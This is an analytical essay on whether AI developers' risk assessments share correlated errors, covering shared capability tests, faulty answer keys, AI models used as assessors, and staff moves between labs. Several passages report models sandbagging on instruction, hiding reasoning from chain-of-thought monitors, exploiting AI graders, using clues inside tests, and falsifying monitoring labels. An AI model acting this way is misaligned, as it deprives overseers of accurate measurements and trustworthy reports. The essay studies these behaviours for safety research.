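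Both models get reassuring results. The more worried company now puts the risk at 0.7% and the other puts it at 0.1%, so both release their models. But if the test is much weaker than they think, and a safe model is only twice as likely as a dangerous one to get that result, the correct figures given their prior beliefs are 14% and 2.6%, and neither company should have released its model. The companies disagreed about the risk throughout, but both made the same mistake about the test.

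If the companies had disagreed widely enough, one of them would have held back. A company that started at 90% would still have put the risk at 15% after the test. But the published estimates don't show whether any developer starts that far from the others when it assesses a particular model. Companies say much more in public about the chance of catastrophe this century than about the chance that next month's release can help make a weapon, and an estimate of one is not an estimate of the other.

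## Can shared capability tests make every developer underestimate risk at once?

A capability evaluation checks whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a secure computer. If a popular evaluation makes models look weaker than they are, every company that uses it will underestimate the danger, however carefully each one runs it. Popular evaluations can also make models look stronger than they are, so it matters which error is more common.

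### From a test to a judgment of risk

Developers first choose which dangers to test for. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Only some cover the risk that a model could copy itself to other computers, manipulate people on a large scale or deceive its own developer. If every company leaves out the same danger, none of them will have test results that reveal it.

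The developer then picks tasks to stand in for the danger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety assessment of that model, suggests that hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices who want to make a known biological weapon. All four of OpenAI's tests for that level of danger are therefore about laboratory work. If the real obstacle is something else, such as planning or obtaining materials, a model could help novices overcome it without scoring well on any of these tests.

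The next step is elicitation, which uses prompting, tools and training to draw out a model's full ability. Seven of the twelve companies that METR compared promise to do this, but a model may still have abilities that its testers don't find. A person or a program then marks the answers, and a faulty answer key can lower every model's score.

Finally, the developer has to interpret the score. OpenAI describes its results as "a lower bound on potential capabilities". A low score shows only that the model did not display an ability under test conditions. Concluding that the model lacks the ability requires a further assumption, which several developers can make at once.

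Suppose each of these five steps adds an independent error of the same size. Two developers that choose the same threats, tasks and scoring, but do their own elicitation and draw their own conclusions, share three fifths of their error variance, so ρ is 0.6. Averaging the estimates of five such developers would reduce error about as much as averaging 1.5 independent estimates. In practice, the steps are unlikely to contribute equally. If most of the error comes from elicitation, developers can share every task and still have fairly independent errors.

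### The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic share

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, came out on 1 September, two days before OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. The companies used several of the same tests and some of the same outside organisations:

| Test or tester | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 |
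|---|---|---|
| Virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | 56%, or 63% if refusals count as correct | 58% |
| SecureBio's tests of evading DNA-order screening | SecureBio ran one | Anthropic ran one, which it plans to drop |
| Dyno Therapeutics' tests of predicting which virus shells assemble | Below OpenAI's threshold | Above Anthropic's threshold |
| ExploitBench, 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 100% of available credit | 222 full exploits in 410 runs |
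| ExploitGym, 869 software flaws | Used | Used |
| Other cyber tests | SEC-bench Pro, SRE-Bench and two internal tests | OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147, which Anthropic helped build |
| Automated AI research | Judged below OpenAI's "High" level | CoBench, an internal test, and tasks from METR |
| Outside testers | SecureBio, Gray Swan, Irregular, UK AI Security Institute | Gray Swan, METR, Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs |

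Google researchers also helped develop ExploitGym, along with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, so three competitors contributed to the same measure of hacking ability.

The overlap is greatest in biology and cybersecurity. An error in SecureBio's virology questions, for example, would affect both companies. CoBench would be hard to share, because it asks a model to use old copies of Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages to diagnose real problems that the company's engineers solved, so an error in it would probably affect only Anthropic.

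Developers that share a test can still make some errors of their own. When Anthropic updated its software for the virology questions, two older models switched order, with Claude Opus 5 falling from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rising from 56% to 59%. But human virologists averaged 22% on the same questions, so neither company would have changed its conclusion over a few points. An error in what the questions measure would be more serious, and neither company could find it by rerunning the test.

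The two companies can also interpret similar tests differently. In Dyno's tests, a model predicts whether altered versions of a harmless virus will form a working shell. Skill at this might indicate an ability to design more dangerous viruses. Anthropic considers a result notable if the model beats a simple use of ESM-2, a freely available protein model, and Mythos 5.1 did. OpenAI set its threshold at a correlation of 0.600 between predicted and actual results, which GPT-6 Astra missed with 0.528. ESM-2 scored 0.288 on OpenAI's version of the test, so Astra's result would have been notable by Anthropic's standard.

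### Correct answers marked wrong

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source software, was for a time the standard test of programming ability. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and tests hidden from the model then check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had seriously flawed tests or descriptions.

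In 49 of these problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a model could fix the bug and still fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

The 82 flawed problems are 16% of the set, so a perfect programmer who failed all of them would score 84%. Before the audit, *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, had put the error rate at 5–10%. It also reports that OpenAI used 477 of the problems for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. The companies dropped a few problems that would not run on their systems, but most of the flawed ones must have remained in both sets, lowering the scores of two competing models for the same reason. This mattered for safety as well as marketing, because OpenAI tracks progress in autonomous programming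 as part of its safety framework.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a clearer example. It tested AI systems on 50 unpublished physics research calculations, each with a numerical answer that would be hard to guess. At first GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got several wrong. The researchers then checked with the experts who had supplied the problems and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. In all these cases Astra's answer matched the corrected one, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Each system attempted the full set only once, so a second run might give a slightly different score.

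Faulty answer keys lower the strongest models' scores the most. Suppose the key to a 50-question test has four wrong answers. A model that can solve half the problems loses about two marks, which hardly changes anyone's opinion of it. A model that can solve them all loses four and appears to fail 8% of the time, when its real failure rate is zero. As models become more capable than the people who write the tests, more of their apparent failures are likely to be the testers' mistakes. This biases every developer that trusts the key towards underestimating what models can do.

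A developer can catch this error by checking how a test is marked. OpenAI examined the public marking program for SEC-bench Pro, which asks models to find security flaws in the software that browsers use to run web pages. The program could not reliably trace an attack to the flaw behind it, which limited how high models could score. For its own assessment, OpenAI had another AI agent analyse the cause of each attack, and it reported the improvement to the test's maintainer. Any developer still using the old program would still have had the error.

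### Setups that hide ability

Refusing to answer dangerous questions can make a model look less capable than it is. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical obstacles to making biological weapons, GPT-6 Astra got 63% right. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, and Astra's was 90%. The threshold, based on experts' answers, was 80%. A developer that looked only at the first score would have wrongly placed Astra below the threshold if it could have correctly answered most of the questions it refused.

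Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests. Most leading developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so without a correction, better safety training would make all their models look less capable. A common correction is to test a "helpful-only" version that has not learned to refuse. Anthropic found that its helpful-only version still refused or performed poorly on a small fraction of biology tasks, and it suspects that this version was also somewhat worse at scientific reasoning. Developers who test helpful-only versions can therefore still underestimate what their models can do, though by less.

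Even telling a model to keep trying can raise its score. In one version of ExploitBench, Anthropic's software did this whenever Mythos 5.1 gave up early, and the average number of attack stages the model completed rose from 11.8 to 12.6 out of 16. In February 2026, scores in Epoch AI's runs of SWE-bench Verified improved significantly after it upgraded the tools and working environment and changed the limits on how much text models could process.

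Developers can also choose between a test's standard setup and one adapted to their own model. Anthropic ran ExploitBench with the standard software that comes with the test, which makes it easier to compare models fairly. But a criminal or a foreign intelligence service can adapt its tools to the model and may get better results from it. If every developer tested for dangerous abilities only in a standard setup, they could all miss the same ones.

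When a model scores close to full marks on a test, a weak setup can't be hiding much ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, so a better setup could hardly have raised the score. But the reasoning that ARC-AGI-3 measures isn't dangerous in itself. Astra scored much further from full marks on several of OpenAI's biology tests, so a weak setup could be hiding more ability there.

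### Models that recognise a test

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do this on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. A second AI model monitored Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for signs of deliberate failure. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of those from the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag in secret.

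Astra was following instructions in this experiment, so the result is evidence of ability, not intent. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1. That is somewhat reassuring, but a monitor that misses sandbagging would produce the same result.

Recognising a test is a more immediate problem when developers want to know how a model behaves. A model that notices it is being watched may follow rules that it would otherwise break. OpenAI looks for cases in which Astra reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, and it lists this kind of awareness among the limits of its alignment tests. But it counts only what the model writes down. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning and nothing else, the model wrote much less, and in some successful attacks on a decoy target it wrote no reasoning at all. (A monitor that could also see the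 model's actions caught every attack.)

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that Astra can also handle mathematics problems of up to 31 minutes without written reasoning, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, however. Anthropic reported in the same week that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling the content of its reasoning.

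Two competitors' models are therefore gaining an ability that would make the same kind of monitoring less reliable. If models do behave better when they recognise a test, both companies will err towards underestimating danger. The size of the effect is unknown and could differ between models. Sharing tests might make it worse, because a model can probably recognise a test that many developers use and discuss in public more easily than one it has never encountered.

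### Tests that make models look too capable

Some of the same tests also contain errors that raise scores. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their published solutions, presumably because the text was in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible from the description alone.

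By September 2026, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the best models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI all scored between 96% and 97%. A model that scores 97% fails only 15 problems, so it passes at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI judged to be seriously flawed. A likely explanation is that the models had memorized the published solutions. The test had once made several companies' models look too weak and by then probably made them look too strong, so the companies shared the error in both periods.

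A test can also be easier than the real job. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of three of the software projects in SWE-bench reviewed AI-written solutions and would have rejected many that had passed the automatic checks. Anthropic's Firefox 147 test is easier than a real attack because it leaves out the browser's sandbox and some other defences. Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, but that doesn't mean it could break into an ordinary user's browser 98% of the time.

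Models sometimes find clues to the answer in the test itself. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to work out which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many did. Some interim versions of the model inferred that only one did from a setting whose name included "single_true". OpenAI is retiring the test.

People can overrate a model's usefulness even without a faulty test. When Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, they typically estimated that it made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that the model less than doubled the company's overall progress. METR suspects that the staff overestimated their own productivity.

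### Which way the errors point for each danger

With known biological weapons, developers now have some protection against a test that scores models too low, because OpenAI and Anthropic both treat their latest models as able to give meaningful help to people with basic training, and apply safeguards accordingly. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out from their tests that new models would help someone make such a weapon.

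The remaining error may well be an overestimate of the danger, since answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. OpenAI accepts that further laboratory studies could change its conclusion. Anthropic doubts that success on the DNA-screening test is strong evidence that the designs would work in living cells, and thinks the automatic marking may pass designs that would fail and reject some that might succeed.

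An underestimate would matter more for new biological weapons, because both companies have concluded that their models fall short of that level. GPT-6 Astra missed the threshold on all four of OpenAI's current tests. Refusals don't seem to explain this, since a helpful-only version missed them too. The thresholds are more open to doubt, since OpenAI says they are difficult to set and based three of them partly on its own discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts.

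Anthropic reached its conclusion differently. Mythos 5.1 passed the company's benchmark on Dyno's virus-shell test and beat three quarters of human participants at designing RNA sequences. But experts who worked with the model found that it rarely produced new ideas, kept returning to the same design and sometimes misjudged scale by a factor of ten. Because the two companies used different methods, their agreement is better evidence than two low scores on the same test would be. They could still share an error in elicitation, because both relied on helpful-only models for part of the work and neither knows how much more a skilled user could get out of them.

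In cybersecurity, the shared tests probably overstate ability somewhat, but the ability is real. OpenAI thinks Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench may be partly due to memory. In one task, the model could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it used a different one it recalled from training. OpenAI then built a version of the test with flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

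OpenAI and Anthropic ran similar tests of hacking ability but rated their models' risk differently. OpenAI put Astra in its highest category of cyber risk, "Critical". Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers, while noting that it was getting closer to the upper one. The models may differ in ability, and the companies define their categories differently. They also report ExploitBench results differently. OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if any one of five attempts succeeds completely, whereas Anthropic's main figure is an average over all attempts. Averaging makes the same model look weaker, which could matter if attackers can try again.

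Tests of automated AI research may understate or overstate a model's ability. Recent models have beaten the best human results on many of Anthropic's older tests, so the company no longer runs them. It now relies largely on its staff's experience of working with the model. CoBench may understate what Mythos 5.1 can do, since the model scored slightly below Claude Opus 5 even though staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. METR's test of speeding up the training of a small language model may overstate what Mythos 5.1 can do. It did markedly better than Anthropic's public models, but METR thinks the model's training may have targeted similar tasks.

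METR agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably could not carry out long research projects reliably by itself. This agreement is only partly independent evidence, because METR ran only a small number of its own tests, over ten working days. It relied mainly on what it already knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. If Anthropic's scores were too low, METR's assessment would probably have been too low as well.

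## Do AI models used as assessors add independent judgments?

AI companies now use AI models to help assess other AI models. Models mark test answers, monitor what a new model writes and does, and carry out some of the safety research that later assessments depend on. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, for example, Chen, Wen and Kirchner at Anthropic had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). If models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, those mistakes can enter every company's risk assessment, even if the companies share no tests or staff.

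### Wrong answers in common

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. For the multiple-choice questions, they counted how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This leaves out agreement on correct answers, which good models would show anyway.

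Each Helm question has three wrong options, so random mistakes would match 33% of the time. The models' mistakes matched 60% of the time, as they would if two models shared a mistake on 40% of the questions they both got wrong and guessed separately on the rest. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, mistakes matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Companies are likely to choose the most accurate models as assessors, so their assessors' errors may be especially correlated. However, faulty answer keys could explain part of the pattern. Suppose the key to a four-option test is wrong on 4% of questions, and models otherwise make independent, random mistakes. Two models that answer half the questions correctly would give the same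 answer on 34% of the questions where both are marked wrong, barely more than the 33% expected by chance. For two models that answer 90% correctly, the figure would be 76%, because most of the matching answers would be correct ones that the key marks wrong.

### Forecasts by three companies' models

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions from the website Metaculus. The answers were already known, and Spiro calculated each forecast's error by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between models. By the formula for averaging estimates, three forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The models also shared a bias toward yes, each overestimating its probability by between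 7 and 14 percentage points on average.

Some of the 0.77 correlation comes from the outcomes rather than the models. Suppose half of a set of events happen, and two forecasters give unrelated numbers scattered around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors still have a correlation of 0.86, because both forecasts are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. The résumé ratings have a similar problem because Kim and colleagues treated a human's rating as the truth, so a mistake by the human counts as an error by every model.

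Forecasts by Metaculus users can be used to correct for the unavoidable part of the models' errors. The users' combined forecast had a mean squared error of 0.084, about half that of the models. If nobody could have done better, removing the unavoidable part leaves a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' errors, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.5 independent forecasters. This correction is approximate, partly because the users may have seen news that the models had not.

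Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Metaculus users' forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but this was explained by their movement towards the truth. The estimated extra movement was 2% of the gap between users and models, not statistically distinguishable from zero. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it is weak evidence that people were unaffected. Metaculus users also forecast much better than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

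The models may instead have learned human biases from human writing. Before ChatGPT's release, users tended to overrate the same kinds of event as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five categories. If the resemblance is real, a company that adds an AI assessor to a human team may partly be counting the team's mistakes twice. But five categories are very few, and the resemblance disappeared in a smaller set of later questions.

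### Voting and debate

Newer models have correlated errors too. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) asked GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 to work out whether 1,189 events had happened. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, probably partly because all three models read the same search results. Developers who all read the same test report would probably have correlated errors for the same reason.

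The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.4%. With independent errors, a simple majority of three models as good as the best would have been right about 92% of the time. The other two models were weaker, so the figure for the actual three would have been lower. When the models debated their answers, accuracy fell to about 76%, lower than any model alone. Kota attributes this to confident but wrong models persuading others to abandon correct answers.

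The panel was more useful for finding questions that needed a human. On 47% of the questions, all three models agreed with high confidence, and they were right on 97.9% of those. A company could accept such answers and send the rest to its staff. But about a dozen of the unanimous answers were wrong, and nothing in the votes distinguished them from the correct ones.

### Approving and rejecting

Li and Hai gave models a task closer to a developer's decision. Twenty-eight models cast 174,384 votes to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs, and answers that might repeat a popular misconception. Li and Hai estimated correlations separately for good and bad items, so unpredictable outcomes could not inflate the correlations as they did in the forecasting study. They had also planted many of the errors in the mathematics solutions and programs, which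 makes the answer keys for those items more trustworthy.

The average correlation between open-weight models (those anyone can download) from different families was 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. With a correlation of 0.6, averaging the estimates of five assessors is worth about 1.5 independent estimates. The correlation between their votes is lower, roughly 0.35 if each assessor is right 80% of the time. This is close to the 0.39 implied by Kohli's figures for nine AI judges.

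Asking the same model again adds very little. Repeated answers from one model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and taking the majority of three answers was hardly better than using one.

A second model from another company may not help much more than one from the same company. After adjusting for ability and type of task, Li and Hai found no clear link between whether two models were from the same family and whether their errors on bad items were correlated. Kim and colleagues did find that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the Hugging Face questions. Agreement varied much more between individual pairs. Li and Hai calculate that if each assessor is right 80% of the time, a majority vote would still have between 21% and 90% of a single assessor's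 error over most of the range of correlations they measured, even with an unlimited number of assessors. A company looking for a second opinion would therefore do better to measure how two models' errors are related than to choose by developer.

### Assessors that resemble the model they assess

Correlated errors also distort the scores that one model gives another. Kim and colleagues tested this by using a leading model's answers as the answer key. The judge marked wrong answers as right when it had made the same mistake, which inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's company. It also marked right answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong, which lowered the scores of stronger models. For example, a perfect model would score 80% if the judge were right 80% of the time.

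A developer's newest model is often stronger than the models available to grade it. In a test of dangerous abilities, grading by weaker models would therefore tend to make the new model look less capable than it is, and this could happen at every company. A reliable answer key written by experts would largely prevent the problem, but experts cannot always supply one.

Tools built from a model can also miss that model's own flaws. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues with activation oracles, AI models trained to answer questions about what is going on inside another model. They built one oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle caught the other model's fixation but often missed its own. If every company audited its models with oracles built from those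 same models, each company might miss a different flaw, so their errors would not become more correlated. They would miss the same flaw only if their models all had it, for instance because of similar training data.

A model may also learn to pursue what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wants it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at this. If graders from different companies share blind spots, a model that has learned to exploit one grader might also get high ratings from the others.

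Giving an assessor more to look at may help more than adding a similar assessor. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, which ptd (2026) quotes in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform*, in some tests the new models evaded monitors that read only their reasoning more often than earlier models did. They rarely evaded monitors that saw everything they did. But some AI assessors may be untrustworthy for reasons other than honest error. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies of misconduct by several developers' models, including falsifying labels used to monitor AI.

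### Judging safety research

Safety research is harder to assess than test answers because often nobody can check which idea is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured whether models could predict which of two research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers scored them alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

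At first the researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. The final test is therefore limited to 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

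The 19 models averaged 52% accuracy, barely better than a coin toss. At that accuracy, a majority vote among them would have been right only about 56% of the time, even if their errors had been completely independent.

Many of the models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions told them not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

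Newer models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 51%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, scored 56%. But with only 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the test cannot reliably rank models with similar scores. The researchers had only about six minutes per proposal before the discussion stage. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

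TASTE also treats the researchers' preferences as the right answers. The ten researchers came from only two research communities, and one of them supplied 38 of the 92 preferences. A model that learned to match these preferences perfectly would probably also learn any mistaken assumptions the researchers shared, and would then add no independent judgment.

### From test questions to catastrophic risk

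None of these correlations measures how often models err together about catastrophic risk. The studies used questions with known answers or, in TASTE, the preferences of experts, but nobody knows the correct answers about a danger that has not yet appeared. Models' errors about such a danger could be more correlated than their errors on tests, because the models have all learned from the same small literature, or less correlated, because an open question leaves more room for different answers.

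The effect of the models' shared errors on developers' estimates also depends on how much developers rely on the models. Suppose half of each developer's error variance comes from its AI assessors and half from its staff, whose errors are independent. If each developer uses a different assessor and the assessors' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the developers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, and averaging five of their estimates reduces error as much as averaging 2.3 independent ones. If they all use the same assessor, the correlation between developers' errors rises to 0.5, and the five estimates are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones.

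Like any shared method, a common assessor could still be worth using if it were accurate enough to make each developer err less often.

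## Do staff moves, training methods and shared ideas spread the same assumptions?

An AI company's researchers help judge how dangerous its models are. Some of them used to work for a competitor, most train models in much the same way as competitors do, and they read many of the same papers. They could therefore share mistaken assumptions with people at other companies without discussing a particular model with them.

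### Why experts agree

Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, built a mathematical model of agreement between experts. Each expert sees the same cues, which are pieces of evidence such as medical tests or past share prices. The expert gives each cue a weight, adds up the weighted cues and makes some random error. The weights are never negative and sum to 1. If any two cues have a correlation of c, and both experts spread their weights equally unevenly, the correlation between their opinions is

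r = [c + (1−c)·Σwᵢvᵢ] / {[c + (1−c)·Σwᵢ²]·(1+δ)}

Here wᵢ and vᵢ are the weights the two experts give to cue i, and δ is the variance of an expert's random error divided by the variance of the opinion without that error.

Suppose two developers judge a model from four cues and make no random error. One gives the cues weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the other uses the same weights in reverse order. Their judgments still have a correlation of 0.67 if the cues are unrelated, and 0.92 if each pair of cues has a correlation of 0.5. Even if one developer used only the first two cues and the other only the last two, each weighted equally, their judgments would have a correlation of 0.67 with cues correlated at 0.5.

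Broomell and Budescu conclude that how closely experts agree usually depends much more on the correlation between the cues they use than on whether they weigh those cues alike. They tested their model on 16 fantasy-baseball enthusiasts, who rated players from four or five statistics. The model correctly predicted which of four groups would agree most (an average correlation of 0.88 between raters) and which would agree least (0.61), but each group had only three to five raters.

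Broomell and Budescu model experts' opinions, not their errors, and assume that the experts have no bias. Accuracy accounts for some of the agreement between experts, but Broomell and Budescu calculate that experts usually agree much more than the accuracy of their cues requires.

AI developers' training methods mainly affect the cues, because they determine how the models behave. Staff moves and shared ideas have more effect on which cues people notice and how much weight they give them. If the baseball result carries over to AI, similar training methods could make developers' judgments more alike than exchanging staff would.

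### Where researchers go

Researchers often move between the leading companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. Within a day, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, left for Anthropic.

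These percentages show where people who left DeepMind went, not where Anthropic's or OpenAI's staff came from. Zeki also found that Anthropic's research and engineering workforce had grown by about 152% a year. At that rate, at least 60% of those staff would have joined within the past year, but many of them may have come from universities or start-ups. Zeki left out managers and executives, who usually make the final decision on a release.

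An analysis by the venture capital firm SignalFire, reported in Fortune (2025), found that engineers at OpenAI and DeepMind were increasingly more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's engineers were to leave for either company.

The direction of staff moves affects how strongly two companies' errors are correlated. Suppose each company's judgment is the average of its staff's views. At first, everyone within a company makes the same error, and the two companies' errors are independent. If the companies swap a quarter of their staff and nobody changes their mind, the correlation between their errors rises from 0 to 0.6. If people move in only one direction and make up a quarter of the company they join, it rises to 0.32.

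The swap also makes both companies more accurate, because their separate errors partly cancel. If errors start with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that at least one company takes a step worth −1 falls from 29% to about 17%, while the chance that both take it rises only from 2.5% to 4%. But if the newcomers persuade everyone at both companies to adopt one company's view, both will take the bad step 16% of the time. So swapping staff can work like pooling estimates if the people who move keep their own opinions.

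Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used a database of about 535 million employment records to trace moves between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. From 2010 to 2022, the share of AI hires that went to the top tenth of firms rose from 55.8% to 73.0%.

In the American network for 2022, firms with many hiring links tended to have links to firms with few, so this concentration does not mean that the leading firms mostly hired from one another. Hiring for other jobs was even more concentrated, with the top tenth taking about 83%. The top American firms of 2022 included JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors, and the data end just as ChatGPT appeared, before much of the frontier companies' growth. The data are therefore weak evidence about whether frontier developers share assumptions.

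### Companies founded by one another's staff

Many AI companies began when researchers left an older one:

| Company | Founded | Where some of its founders came from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Ilya Sutskever came from Google |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei and his co-founders came from OpenAI |
| Mistral AI | 2023 | Arthur Mensch came from DeepMind, and his two co-founders from Meta |
| xAI | 2023 | Elon Musk had helped found OpenAI |
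| Reflection AI | 2024 | Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou came from DeepMind |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Ilya Sutskever came from OpenAI |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 2026 | David Silver came from DeepMind |
| Discovery Loop | 2026 | Jeff Dean and three colleagues came from Google DeepMind |

Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. They and their former colleagues saw the same early evidence that larger models trained on more text kept improving. Both companies later invested heavily in that approach.

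Companies founded by people from the same employer can still hold different beliefs, because some founders leave when they think their employer is wrong. Yann LeCun, for example, left Meta to found AMI Labs, which works on an alternative to language models.

### Leaving over a disagreement

Disagreements about risk can also sort people between companies. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about how to develop AI safely. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024, complained publicly that safety had come second to products, and joined Anthropic. A larger share of Anthropic's employees than of OpenAI's or Google's signed the petition to pace the frontier, which fits this pattern.

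Sorting makes companies' judgments less alike, but that can make the unilateralist's curse worse. Suppose two companies of equal size are considering a step whose true value is −0.5. At each company, staff estimates are normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of 1. If each company acts on its staff's average estimate, neither goes ahead. Now suppose the most worried third of the first company's staff swap places with the most optimistic third of the second's. The first company's average rises to +0.23 and the second's falls to −1.23. The first company now goes ahead, although nobody has changed their mind and the average across both companies is still −0.5.

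Sorting helps if the field as a whole is too optimistic. If both companies' averages had started at +0.5 for the same bad step, both would have taken it. After the swap, the second company's average would be −0.23, so it would hold back and might warn others.

It is unclear how many moves are related to risk. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of rivals' pay offers, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale and the chance to own shares before a stock market listing. A former engineer also said that people who had joined to do research were suddenly asked to build products. None of these reasons would make worried researchers much more or less likely to leave than optimistic ones.

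### What similar training teaches developers

The leading companies all use pretraining followed by reinforcement learning. In one common form of reinforcement learning, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published an influential version of this method in 2017. Two of them, Amodei from OpenAI and Leike from DeepMind, later worked at Anthropic.

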